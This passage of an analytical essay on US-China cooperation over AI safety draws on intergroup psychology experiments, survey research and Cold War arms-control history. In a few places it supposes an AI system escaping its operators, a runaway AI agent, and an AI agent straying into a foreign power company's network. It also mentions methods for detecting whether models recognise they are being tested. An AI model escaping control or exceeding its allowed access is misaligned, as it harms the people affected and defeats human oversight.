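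That afternoon the staff introduced what Sherif and colleagues call a superordinate goal, an aim that both groups wanted and neither could reach alone. They had secretly shut the valve on the camp's water tank and stuffed sacking into its tap. They told the boys the water had failed and about 25 people were needed to find out why. Each search party came from a single group, but they all ended up at the tank, thirsty, and took turns trying to clear the tap. When the water came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had brought no canteens.

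The goodwill ended at supper, when the boys threw food again. The next morning, when the Rattlers heard about a possible camping trip, their leader asked, "Are those damn Eagles going?"

So the staff set more tasks. Each group paid $3.50 towards hiring a film. They swapped parts to put up their tents, and used the tug-of-war rope to pull a truck whose driver pretended it wouldn't start. They took turns performing for each other at the last campfire and went home on the same bus. On the way, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone.

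Sherif and colleagues also questioned the boys after the tournament and again at the end of the camp (all figures are percentages):

| | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, end of camp | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4 | 36.4 | 7.5 | 23.2 |
| Most disliked boys who were in the other group | 75 | 15 | 95 | 47.1 |
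| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53 | 4.5 | 76.9 | 22.6 |

These are large changes for less than a week, though most of the boys' friends were still in their own group.

### What the staff did, and what the experiment lacked

The staff helped make the boys enemies. Sherif and colleagues acknowledge that the staff adjusted the scores to keep the tournament close, and arranged the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win. They feared that the Eagles, the smaller group, would fall apart if they lost.

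Gina Perry, a psychologist who interviewed some of the boys and staff decades later, found more interference. She writes in *The view from the boys* (2014) that the staff supplied the matches for burning flags, whereas in the original account one of the Eagles found them. The staff had also picked athletic boys, whom they expected to be competitive, and let them fight with food and insult each other. Boys used to stricter camps could easily have taken this as permission. Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the experimenters were a third group at the camp.

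An earlier attempt, in New York State in 1953, had failed. Some of the boys had made friends before the staff divided them into teams, and they resented being separated. According to Perry, a senior counsellor called the winners of one game "soft" for congratulating the losers, and staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other. The boys accused the staff of favouritism. One of them found a staff notebook that confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment and they were supposed to fight. Sherif and colleagues say more briefly that the study had to end because the boys blamed the camp administration for the friction.

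The 1953 failure makes the 1954 result less impressive, because it suggests that competition does not reliably turn groups into enemies, even when adults push them to. The failure also matters for AI, because officials who suspect that someone has invented or exaggerated a shared danger to manipulate them may turn against whoever announced it, as the Chinese newspapers did when American executives called for a slowdown.

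The 1954 study also had only one pair of groups. There was no comparison pair that had contact alone for the whole period, or that the staff left to calm down. The contact trial lasted two days, straight after the raids, while the joint tasks were spread over the next five. Some of the improvement may have come from time or from the end of the tournament. The food fights stopped after a cook told the boys that she could not make such good meals if she had to keep cleaning up, which appealed to their wish for good food and was not a joint task.

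Tyerman and Spencer (1983) later tested Sherif's ideas on scouts who already knew one another. Loyalty within each group fell during the camp instead of rising, although the scouts responded to appeals for cooperation much as Sherif would have predicted. American and Chinese AI researchers are more like these scouts than the strangers in Sherif's Oklahoma study, since many have studied or worked together. That may make them harder to turn into enemies, but their governments have a long history of conflict, while the boys' tournament lasted only four days.

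### When a shared goal works

For Sherif and colleagues, a superordinate goal is one that both groups want too badly to ignore and that neither can achieve alone. They also found that one task was not enough, because the boys needed several to develop habits such as taking turns and then use them elsewhere.

Each group also has to think the work is divided fairly. When the boys paid for the film, the 11 Rattlers owed 31 cents each and the nine Eagles owed 39 cents each. Nobody objected, because the two groups had split the cost equally. Governments will find this harder. An equal cut in the speed of AI development would keep China behind, while Washington would see an unequal cut as helping a competitor.

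The staff at Robbers Cave also made sure that every joint task succeeded, which real governments cannot do. In 1977 Stephen Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger tested what happens after a failure. They had groups compete, cooperate or work independently, and then gave them a joint task whose result they controlled. Success made the groups like each other more, whatever their history, but groups that had competed liked each other less after a failure, probably because they already had a habit of blaming each other.

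These were small laboratory groups, but two competing governments could face the same problem. If their first joint project is ambitious and fails, each may conclude that the other sabotaged it or never meant to help. They would do better to start with a project they are likely to finish.

### Is preventing an AI accident a shared goal?

The United States and China both want to avoid a serious AI accident, and each can do some of the work alone, such as testing its own models and securing its own laboratories. This is why Sheehan can propose that they work on safety in parallel. But neither can make the other's systems safe, so a country that takes every precaution can still suffer from an accident that starts abroad. The two countries therefore depend on each other, but less than the boys who needed each other to pull the truck.

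It is also uncertain whether each side sees the danger. The boys could turn a tap and find that no water came out, but loss of control of an AI system is a forecast, and people with different information can disagree about it. Chinese delegates in Geneva treated it as almost theoretical, and some Chinese engineers still think it is a problem for whoever is ahead. More recent warnings in Chinese official publications suggest that the two sides' views have moved closer. A joint test of a real model would help more than another warning, because both sides would see the result for themselves.

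One country may also gain by leaving precautions to the other. Suppose each country's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident in which each country loses 100 points, and precautions cut that chance to 2 per cent. If one country takes precautions, each country then loses 8 fewer points on average.

If each country must give up 5 points to take precautions, it should take them whatever the other does, since it gets back 8. If it must give up 12, a country that acts alone loses 4 points, while the other gains 8 without doing anything. If both act, each gives up 12 points and saves 16, ending 4 points better off than if neither had acted. But each would do better still if only the other acted.

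So countries can take easy precautions without an agreement, but burdensome ones create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is tempted to leave the precautions to the other. Precautions that slow development are likely to be burdensome, because the country that takes them may also lose ground in the race. Calling accident prevention a common goal does not remove the temptation. The boys had less chance to leave the work to others, partly because everyone could see who was pulling on the rope.

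Success is also harder for the two governments to notice. Both groups cheered when the truck started, but if no accident happens, officials may never know whether their cooperation prevented one. An exercise on the incident channel, or a joint repair of a known software flaw, would at least give them a result they could see.

In his 1949 camp, Sherif had used a different kind of shared goal, uniting the boys against a common enemy. It worked, but he and his colleagues rejected it for Robbers Cave because a common enemy only widens the conflict. Governments might respond to some AI dangers in a similar way, for example if Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict every other country's AI in the name of safety. An AI system that has escaped its operators is more like the water snake that appeared at the boys' swimming place. Rattlers and Eagles stood together on the pier discussing it for about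 15 minutes, then swam together at another spot. Neither group could blame the other for the snake because nobody had sent it, but an escaped AI system would have an American or Chinese developer.

### What contact can do

Gordon Allport, in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice under four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share goals, they cooperate to reach them, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. The boys' shared meals at Robbers Cave met the first condition but not the second or third, and the staff stayed away, so the failure of those meetings does not show that contact is useless.

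Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies of contact in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*. People with more contact were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21. The relationship was stronger when contact met Allport's conditions, but it also appeared without them. But in many of these studies people had chosen their own contacts, and less prejudiced people may be more willing to meet the other group.

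Random assignment deals with this problem. In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the 27 randomized trials they found that measured attitudes at least a day after the contact began. The average effect was about 0.39 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.19, so contact still seemed to work on average. But the effect was much weaker in trials on racial or ethnic prejudice, and none of those trials studied adults over 25. There is therefore the least evidence about the kind of people who negotiate about AI.

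Tsinghua University's CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). These are "Track 2" talks, in which scholars, scientists and former officials speak unofficially. They have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures. The project has also produced three reports on AI terminology, which gave the participants a shared task as well as topics to discuss.

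The talks fit Allport's conditions better than the camp meals did, because experts of similar standing work on a common product. Support from the authorities has been less steady, at least in Washington. The official Geneva channel lapsed while the unofficial talks went on.

Xiao and colleagues say that the rounds have continually deepened mutual understanding, and Xiao reports having seen many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. This is useful testimony from someone who was there, but it doesn't measure the effect of the meetings. Experts who agree to attend are probably already more open to the other side than their colleagues are. To find out whether the meetings changed anyone's mind, a researcher would have to question participants before and after, and compare them with similar experts who had not been invited.

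Even a proven effect on participants might not extend to the officials who decide whether to believe a safety claim. A Chinese scientist may come to trust one American colleague and still distrust American laboratories. Participants' allies at home may also suspect them of becoming too lenient toward the other side. At Robbers Cave, this suspicion faded as the joint tasks continued, and Sherif and colleagues report that boys no longer saw mixing with the other group as betrayal.

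Liking someone is also different from having good reason to believe their claims. If an American official discounts every Chinese test result out of prejudice, contact may correct that mistake, but it may also lead the official to make another by accepting results that nobody has checked. The scientists' knowledge of each other's methods is more useful for judging a claim than how well they get on.

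### Osgood's small steps

Scientists can meet for years while their governments wait for each other to make the first concession. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way to break this deadlock in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

Under GRIT, one state announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small conciliatory steps, describing each one beforehand and carrying it out on schedule. It invites the rival to respond but takes each step whether or not the rival does. The steps are easy to verify and too small to leave the state unable to defend itself. If the rival responds, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state answers firmly but only enough to restore its position, then resumes the conciliatory steps.

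Announcing a step in advance makes it harder for the rival to dismiss it as an accident or a sign of weakness. Continuing to take steps for a while when the rival doesn't respond also helps, because a rival that suspects a trick has to explain why the other side keeps making concessions. In Kydd's model of costly signals, however, an insincere state can also take very small steps in order to cheat later.

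An American laboratory could, for instance, announce a date for publishing its method for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It would publish on that date regardless of what Chinese laboratories did, and invite them to release something comparable. A few months later it could publish another method. Chinese researchers could try each method on their own models, so they would not have to rely on the laboratory's claims about how useful it is.

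Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory tests of Osgood's ideas in 1978. In most of them, people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma for points or small sums, often against an opponent whose moves the experimenter had programmed. The results generally supported Osgood's ideas. Players cooperated more when the opponent announced cooperative moves and then made them, and conciliation worked better when it came from an opponent strong enough to retaliate.

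Osgood's plan requires a state to act consistently over time. This is much harder for a divided government than for an experimenter using a programmed opponent, which has no elections, competing ministries or changes of mind. In 2026, for example, the American government pursued AI talks with China while adding new chip restrictions, and observers in Beijing had to decide which represented its policy.

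The usual real-world example began on 10 June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev praised the speech, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and in October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

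The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this series of moves "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article, and argued that it supported a psychological approach like Osgood's. But the series had no comparison case, as an experiment would. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months before the speech, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which gave Khrushchev another reason to improve relations with Washington. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also already agreed to hold test-ban talks when Kennedy gave the speech. The Americans gave up little by pausing tests, since they had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous year.

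The speech may still have helped by making it easier for Khrushchev to respond. But the case cannot show that small steps would have worked without the fear that came before them. The 2026 AI talks have the same problem, because they followed the alarm over Mythos.

### A common identity and its limits

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio suggested that shared tasks reduce bias by changing whom people count as "us". In an experiment they published with colleagues in 1989, students worked in two groups of three. The experimenters then encouraged some of them to think of themselves as one group of six, and others as six individuals. Both changes reduced bias. Students in the single group came to like the former outsiders more, while those encouraged to see themselves as individuals came to like their former teammates less.

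Sun Chenghao of CISS proposes something similar for AI. Sun thinks approaching cooperation through risk could help the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. An official who accepted this description might consider whether a Chinese safety measure reduces the common risk, not only whether it helps China.

People can resist a common identity when it threatens one they value. In 2000 Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg published an experiment with humanities and science students at an Australian university. Students showed the most bias towards their own field when the researchers stressed only the university they shared. Bias was lower when the researchers stressed both the university and the separate fields.

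Neither government will ask its officials to stop thinking of themselves as American or Chinese. A common identity can also look like one side's identity under another name. Cai Cuihong's objection to China "being folded passively" into American review frameworks partly reflects this concern, so Chinese officials might accept shared standards more readily if Chinese institutes had visibly written half of them.

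The boys at Robbers Cave kept their separate identities while they cooperated. On the truck ride to the Arkansas border, they alternated the Eagles' songs with the Rattlers' without anyone suggesting it. When the Eagles got off at their cabin that evening, the Rattlers shouted goodbye to them by name.

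## Experiments and surveys on how Americans and Chinese judge each other

Researchers have also tested how Americans and Chinese judge each other's countries, mostly with survey experiments, in which everyone answers the same questions but the researchers randomly vary what people read or do first. These studies are about military disputes, treaties and trade. None varied whether an AI safety claim came from an American or a Chinese developer, so applying their results to such claims still requires inference, though less than applying results from studies of football fans or boys at a summer camp.

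### The same dispute in two countries

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran an experiment on the American and Chinese publics to test whether ordinary people think in the way that produces a security dilemma. They also tested whether perspective taking, or deliberately imagining a situation as the other side sees it, calms such disputes, as many scholars of international relations had hoped.

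*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, describes a 2016 survey of Americans and Chinese that used two scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. Respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. The Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than the Americans judged Chinese ones.

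Some respondents first had to consider the other side's perspective. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory move with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more eager to escalate after the Americans backed down, which they tended to see as a sign of weakness.

The Chinese result may have arisen because imagining another person's view adds no new information, so people have to fill in the rival's thoughts from what they already believe. A Chinese respondent who thinks Washington wants to contain China will imagine containment in more detail when asked to think like an American official. A Chinese official trying to work out why Anthropic held Mythos back could likewise become more suspicious.

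The result is also awkward for Osgood's plan of small conciliatory steps, since the first step might invite a push instead of a reply.

American opinion of China has changed since 2016. The share of Americans who saw China as an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Abbe, who suggests that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did. But the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, so only a new experiment could show how Americans would react today.

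In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) report parallel experiments from early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded people in both countries of conditions that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and the other side feels threatened too. None of the reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

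A short reminder is a weak test of those theories because it doesn't change the weapons or the trade. It is a fairer test of whether a speech can persuade the public. Leaders who want public support for an AI agreement probably can't rely on pointing out that an accident would hurt both countries.

### When imagining the other side helps

Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, got a more hopeful result from 6,292 Americans over three rounds of surveys. They asked whether the United States should accept a treaty with China or India on climate change or nuclear weapons. Some respondents first had to consider the treaty as the Chinese or Indian leader would.

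This modestly increased support for the treaties. The whole effect came from people with weak attachments to a political party, whichever treaty or country they had read about. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, the researchers' summary on the Journal of Politics blog, identifies these people as independents and moderate Republicans. It says the exercise worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country, and much less by making them think harder about strategy.

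The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, Americans became somewhat more cooperative after imagining the other side's view. Only the Chinese respondents became more hostile, and Casler and Groves surveyed no one in China.

The subject probably matters as well. Both countries might gain from a treaty, while in a military dispute the other side may be about to take something. Abbe cites the psychologist Jason Pierce and his colleagues, who call perspective taking a "relational amplifier". People who expect to cooperate notice shared interests when they imagine the other's view, and people who expect to compete notice threats.

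Another experiment that Abbe describes supports this explanation. Students in Zhejiang, China, played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Those who had taken the partner's perspective sent more under cooperative conditions and less under competitive ones. Nationality can't explain the difference, because all the players were students in the same province.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses replication data from experiments in China and the United States. It reports that perspective taking made people less inclined to escalate, and that nationalism predicted support for escalation more consistently than perspective taking reduced it. Until other researchers have checked the analysis, the preprint is a reason to be cautious about the Chinese result but not to discard that result.

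If perspective taking amplifies both shared concerns and suspicion, officials should use it selectively. An American who imagines how Beijing sees the spread of biological weapons will probably find a shared worry, but one who imagines how it sees chip exports will probably find reasons for Beijing to cheat. Officials who begin with chips may then be more suspicious when they turn to biological weapons.

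A simulated arms race with Canadian participants complicates this advice. Although the players were told to maximise their own gains against an "enemy", pairs in which both players were good at taking the other's perspective gained more jointly and reached more peaceful outcomes. Pairs with more empathy, meaning sympathetic concern, reached fewer peaceful outcomes. The players negotiated face to face, so they may have been able to correct their guesses about each other as they talked, which survey respondents cannot do.

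Abbe recommends what she calls perspective seeking, or gathering information that could disprove an assumption about the other side. For example, an American official judging a Chinese laboratory's safety claim would find out what the laboratory has to submit to its regulator before deciding why it publishes so little. Sheehan's long technical conversations would serve the same purpose.

### Cultural habits in explaining behaviour

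Abbe also reviews research on whether Americans and Chinese explain behaviour differently. In many experiments, Western participants attributed people's actions to their character, while East Asian participants also considered the circumstances. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found that American newspaper reports of murders focused on the killer's personality and attitudes, while Chinese reports focused on the situation. American participants assumed that a speaker believed an argument even when they knew the speaker had been paid to make it.

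Americans with this habit could misjudge Chinese laboratories. If DeepSeek publishes little about its tests, an American may conclude that the company is secretive or careless, without asking what its regulator requires or how many safety staff it can afford. Abbe describes a related mistake in Iraq in 2003, when the American-led authority assumed that senior members of Saddam Hussein's party were true believers and purged them. Similarly, what many Chinese researchers say about safety may have little to do with the Communist Party's aims.

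In the experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, the Chinese judged a rival's military moves more harshly than the Americans did, although the evidence above suggests they should have been better at seeing the pressures behind those moves. A general habit of thought, measured with strangers and neutral tasks, is evidently a poor guide to how people judge a country they already distrust.

Another of Abbe's sources may help explain this. In experiments by Chi-yue Chiu and colleagues, people who wanted a quick, definite answer relied more on their own culture's usual explanation, which was an individual's character for the Americans and a group's character for the Chinese participants. A foreign government is a group. Fatigue and time pressure both increase the wish for a quick answer, so in a crisis, officials in either capital may be more likely to choose the least generous explanation.

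The cultural differences are averages, and some were measured in Korean, Japanese or Singaporean participants rather than mainland Chinese ones. Researchers don't always find them. In one study that Abbe cites, Americans and Chinese did 12 cognitive tasks under standardised conditions and showed very few differences. In another, British and Taiwanese adults made similar mistakes when they had to consider what someone else could see.

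People can also exaggerate cultural differences. Shira Mor and colleagues found that American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were, when in fact the groups were quite similar. American adults estimated Chinese students' values more accurately after the researchers prompted them to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student. An official who has just taken a course on Chinese culture might therefore attribute a Chinese laboratory's silence to culture even when an American laboratory would have stayed silent too.

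### Committees and first impressions

Both governments judge a rival's claims largely in committees, whose members might correct one another's mistakes. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large experiments to test whether groups do this. They studied biases including reactive devaluation, which the Gorbachev experiment had shown in individuals, and intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that someone's actions were deliberate.

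Groups were just as biased as individuals, with no significant difference between groups whose members decided as equals and those that worked in a hierarchy. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to disagree among themselves.

An interagency group will therefore probably discount a Chinese proposal for joint testing as much as a single official would. Intentionality bias is more worrying for the incident channel. If an American AI agent accidentally enters a Chinese power company's network, a committee in Beijing may be at least as quick as a single official to call it an attack.

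In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) studied how groups judge an adversary's resolve, or its determination to stand firm. Groups began with significantly higher estimates of resolve than individuals did, and they changed their minds less when they received new information, including costly signals.

A country can be determined to win the AI race and still test its models honestly. But a committee that starts out sure of a rival's determination will probably doubt any promise that would slow the rival down. If the committee also gives new evidence less weight, the rival has to provide more evidence to convince it.

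In the earlier worked example, an official's belief that the rival was sincere rose from 0.3 to 0.87 after two independent tests, each of which multiplied the odds by four. If a committee also starts at 0.3 but only doubles the odds after each test, its belief rises to 0.46, then 0.63, then 0.77, so it needs three tests to pass the two-thirds threshold.

First impressions would then be hard to undo. CAISI published its more favorable findings on GLM-5.2 after its harsh ones on DeepSeek, and they may have changed fewer minds in Washington than if they had come first.

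In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of Kydd's model, the chance of reassuring a partner also depended heavily on the initial level of trust. They conclude that reassurance can ease the security dilemma, but that pessimists may be right about some of the psychological barriers to cooperation.

Haste probably makes matters worse. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of American Cold War documents and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that intuitive thinking favoured retaliation and shows of resolve, while careful thinking favoured diplomacy. A government that receives a warning about a runaway AI agent may have only minutes to decide what it means, which is a reason to agree on the likely cases beforehand.

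### Feeling powerful and feeling threatened

Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* finds that feeling their own country is powerful makes people see more threats. Among Russian elites, a sense that Russia was powerful predicted feelings of threat more consistently than competing explanations did. In an American experiment, rising power produced a greater sense of threat than declining power.

Pomeroy also analysed all the available Cold War papers in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official collection of American diplomatic documents. In them, a stronger sense of American power was associated with a greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The documents are useful evidence because officials wrote them in private and not in response to a survey.

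The documents alone can't show whether officials felt threatened or powerful first. They may have felt threatened, built up the armed forces, and felt powerful as a result. The experiment avoids that problem, though its participants were not making foreign policy.

If Pomeroy is right, measuring the American lead in AI will do little to calm Washington. That would fit Qian's observation that people there still describe China as catching up, whatever the evaluations show. The result also weakens the racing models' hopeful prediction that a leader with a long lead can be careful, because that leader has to feel secure enough to use the time. China's leaders could likewise become more fearful of American AI as their own improves.

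### What the two publics think

A Carnegie Endowment survey (2013) of the public and elites in the United States and China found little strategic trust, but only small minorities saw the other country as an enemy. Most elites in both countries and most of the American public called the other country a competitor, as did a plurality of the Chinese public. Substantial minorities saw it as a partner.

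More recent surveys found colder attitudes, although they asked different questions. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues surveyed the Chinese public between April and June 2025. Only 17 per cent saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. In the 2026 Pew figures that Abbe cites, 71 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, but 60 per cent described it as a competitor, again the most common description.

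People who want both cooperation and containment see the two countries' interests as partly shared and partly conflicting, so public opinion in China would probably not prevent a limited agreement on AI accidents, though it would not create much pressure for one.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may see the risks as a reason why their own armed forces need the technology.

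This is relevant to the hope that a shared danger will lead the two countries to cooperate. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI may support joint limits on it, or may want their own country to develop it first. The survey can't fully separate these reactions, because a person could want both, and it asked about weapons and other military uses, not about safety tests or treaties.

The publics do agree on one limit. Fully autonomous lethal force, with no human decision, was the least popular of the six military uses in every country. The agreement on military decisions that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached would therefore be easy for both governments to defend at home.

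The way leaders describe an agreement can also affect whether the other side can keep it. During the trade war, Kai Quek and his co-authors ran an experiment on "win frames", which present an outcome as a victory. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises the results. Some frames reduced the disapproval the Chinese government faced from its own public for backing down. But the same frames could undermine Beijing's effort to calm the dispute when the Americans used them, even if the Americans were backing down.

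If these results carry over to AI, an American president who celebrates a Chinese safety promise as his own victory makes the promise harder for Beijing to keep, and one announced in a low-key joint statement might last longer.

### What American professionals say with their names attached

People who write about China for a living may sound more suspicious of it than they are. For the draft paper *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 foreign-policy and security professionals between August and October 2023. They also interviewed 55 people in the field. Most survey respondents worked at think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and 43 per cent had some government experience.

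Their feelings about China were cold, averaging 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, but they disagreed about what to do. This table gives the answers of those who had been promised anonymity, as percentages, weighted to correct for the small number of Republicans:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78 | 9 | 13 |
| The US military should defend Taiwan against an invasion | 57 | 19 | 24 |
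| Without rapid containment of China, US and allied security is in jeopardy | 34 | 23 | 43 |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" | 33 | 18 | 49 |
| Engagement with China was a failure | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| The president should declare a new Cold War | 3 | 4 | 93 |

These answers show that the profession sees more than a zero-sum contest. Agreement on cooperation is broad partly because the question doesn't specify which concerns are shared or what cooperation would require giving up. Someone could support cooperation in general and still oppose every specific proposal on AI.

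Cerny and Truex also tested whether people answered differently when they had to give their names. They promised half the sample anonymity and asked the other half to type in a name that only the researchers would see. Overall, this made little difference.

Giving their names seemed to affect the answers of one group, the 108 people (about 22 per cent) who said at the end of the survey that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. In this group, those who had given their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to favour containing it quickly. The differences were about a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey.

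This finding is tentative for several reasons. The researchers did not plan the comparison in advance. The question about pressure came after the request for a name, so the request could have affected who answered yes to it. People with warmer views of China were also more likely to quit after the request, which could by itself make the remaining named group look more hawkish. Cerny and Truex argue that these departures instead hid part of the effect. Only 6.3 per cent of those invited completed the survey.

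The interviews make the pressure more believable. Interviewees said they feared that others would think them naive or compromised by their ties to China. Some said they put moderate advice in the language of threat so that others would listen, a habit Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring". One interviewee called the result "hawkflation".

A Chinese reader who judges American opinion from think tank publications could therefore overestimate how many experts reject China's safety claims outright. American readers could make the same mistake about Chinese experts, because a Chinese analyst who finds an American safety report convincing may have good reasons not to say so in print, and a survey like this one would be much harder to run in Beijing. Each side would then take the other's public suspicion as sincere and respond by expressing more suspicion itself.

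### From members of the public to officials

Most of these experiments used ordinary people, who do not negotiate AI agreements. One might expect officials to be less biased because they have training, staff and intelligence reports. Kertzer (2022) tested this assumption in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* by collecting 162 paired treatments. In each pair, researchers had tried the same experimental change on members of a political elite and on the public, and Kertzer compared how strongly the two groups reacted.

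He found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between elites and the public. He also found that, in 43 years of American opinion surveys on foreign policy, much of the gap between their attitudes came from who the elites were, not from their expertise. For instance, if leaders are more often older and university-educated, they will differ from the average citizen in the way that other older graduates do.

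This makes it reasonable to expect officials to show some of the biases that researchers find in the public, though any particular result may not carry over. An average across 162 comparisons can hide some in which elites behaved quite differently from the public, and the Chinese reaction to perspective taking may be one of them. Politicians also answer surveys alone and with nothing at stake.

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) provides more direct evidence on costly signals through an experiment on decision-makers from Israel's parliament. The signals changed both the politicians' and the public's estimates of the sender's resolve, much as the theory predicts. But the politicians disagreed about how credible the signals were, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained the disagreement better than their military or political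 experience did.

Researchers could run a similar paired experiment on AI. They would give officials and members of the public the same safety report, attribute it to a laboratory in Beijing, San Francisco or London, and tell half of the participants that an independent institute had repeated the tests. If that half still judged the Chinese and American versions differently, the difference would point to bias.

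Until someone does this, the Israeli result suggests that the same Chinese concession will persuade some officials in Washington and not others, regardless of their experience. The outcome then depends on who is advising the president. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more that hawks dominated the debate, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after allowing for his own views.

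## Checking claims without trust: arms control and AI

American officials spent four decades judging Soviet promises before they had to judge Chinese ones. In 1960 the social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union and asked people about the United States. They told him that the American government was the aggressor, deceived its own people and could not be trusted. Americans were saying much the same about the Soviet government. His 1961 report, which Abbe quotes, called the Soviet picture of America "a mirror image" of the American picture of the Soviet Union.

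Bronfenbrenner later told a story about American schoolchildren who wondered why Russian roads had trees along them. Residua's *Young Trees* (1983), a page on a personal website, reprints it. One child suggested that the trees stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, and another that planting them made work for prisoners. When asked about trees along American roads, the children said the trees gave shade and kept the dust down. They explained the same fact differently for each country because they inferred the motive from what they already believed.

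This is weak evidence about governments, because Bronfenbrenner was reporting conversations he had as a traveller in a country where a frank answer could be dangerous. The two sides' matching images of each other also don't show that both are wrong, since one government may really be more aggressive.

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied one decision-maker, John Foster Dulles, more systematically. He collected several hundred of Dulles's public statements and scored how they described the Soviet Union, for instance as friendly or hostile, strong or weak, good or bad. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as friendlier, he tended to describe the country as weaker and less successful, but his opinion of its character hardly changed. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed this to economic need and suggested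 that the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons.

Dulles also had political reasons to sound firm in public. In private he told colleagues that Soviet behaviour had improved, though he still thought the Soviet Union's ultimate intentions were bad. *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, Ullrich's doctoral thesis, finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

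He may not have been irrational either. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that people usually fit new information to what they already believe, and must, because no theory explains every fact. Winston Churchill was right about the Nazis and Neville Chamberlain, who tried to appease Hitler, was wrong, but Jervis observed that both men fitted each Nazi action to their existing views.

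Jervis thought that officials more often hold on to a view too long than give it up too soon. But telling them to keep an open mind won't help much if the evidence supports several readings. They need evidence that only a sincere rival can produce.

### Biological weapons

*Perceived Images*, which the United Nations disarmament institute (UNIDIR) first issued in 1986 and reissued in 2023, says success in arms control would depend on an accurate picture of the other side's intentions, fears and interests. Two Cold War cases suggest success depends at least as much on what the other side can check.

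In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned developing or holding such weapons but provided for no inspections.

The American claim was true, but Soviet officials reportedly did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. Part of the main American laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre, which a suspicious observer could see as a cover.

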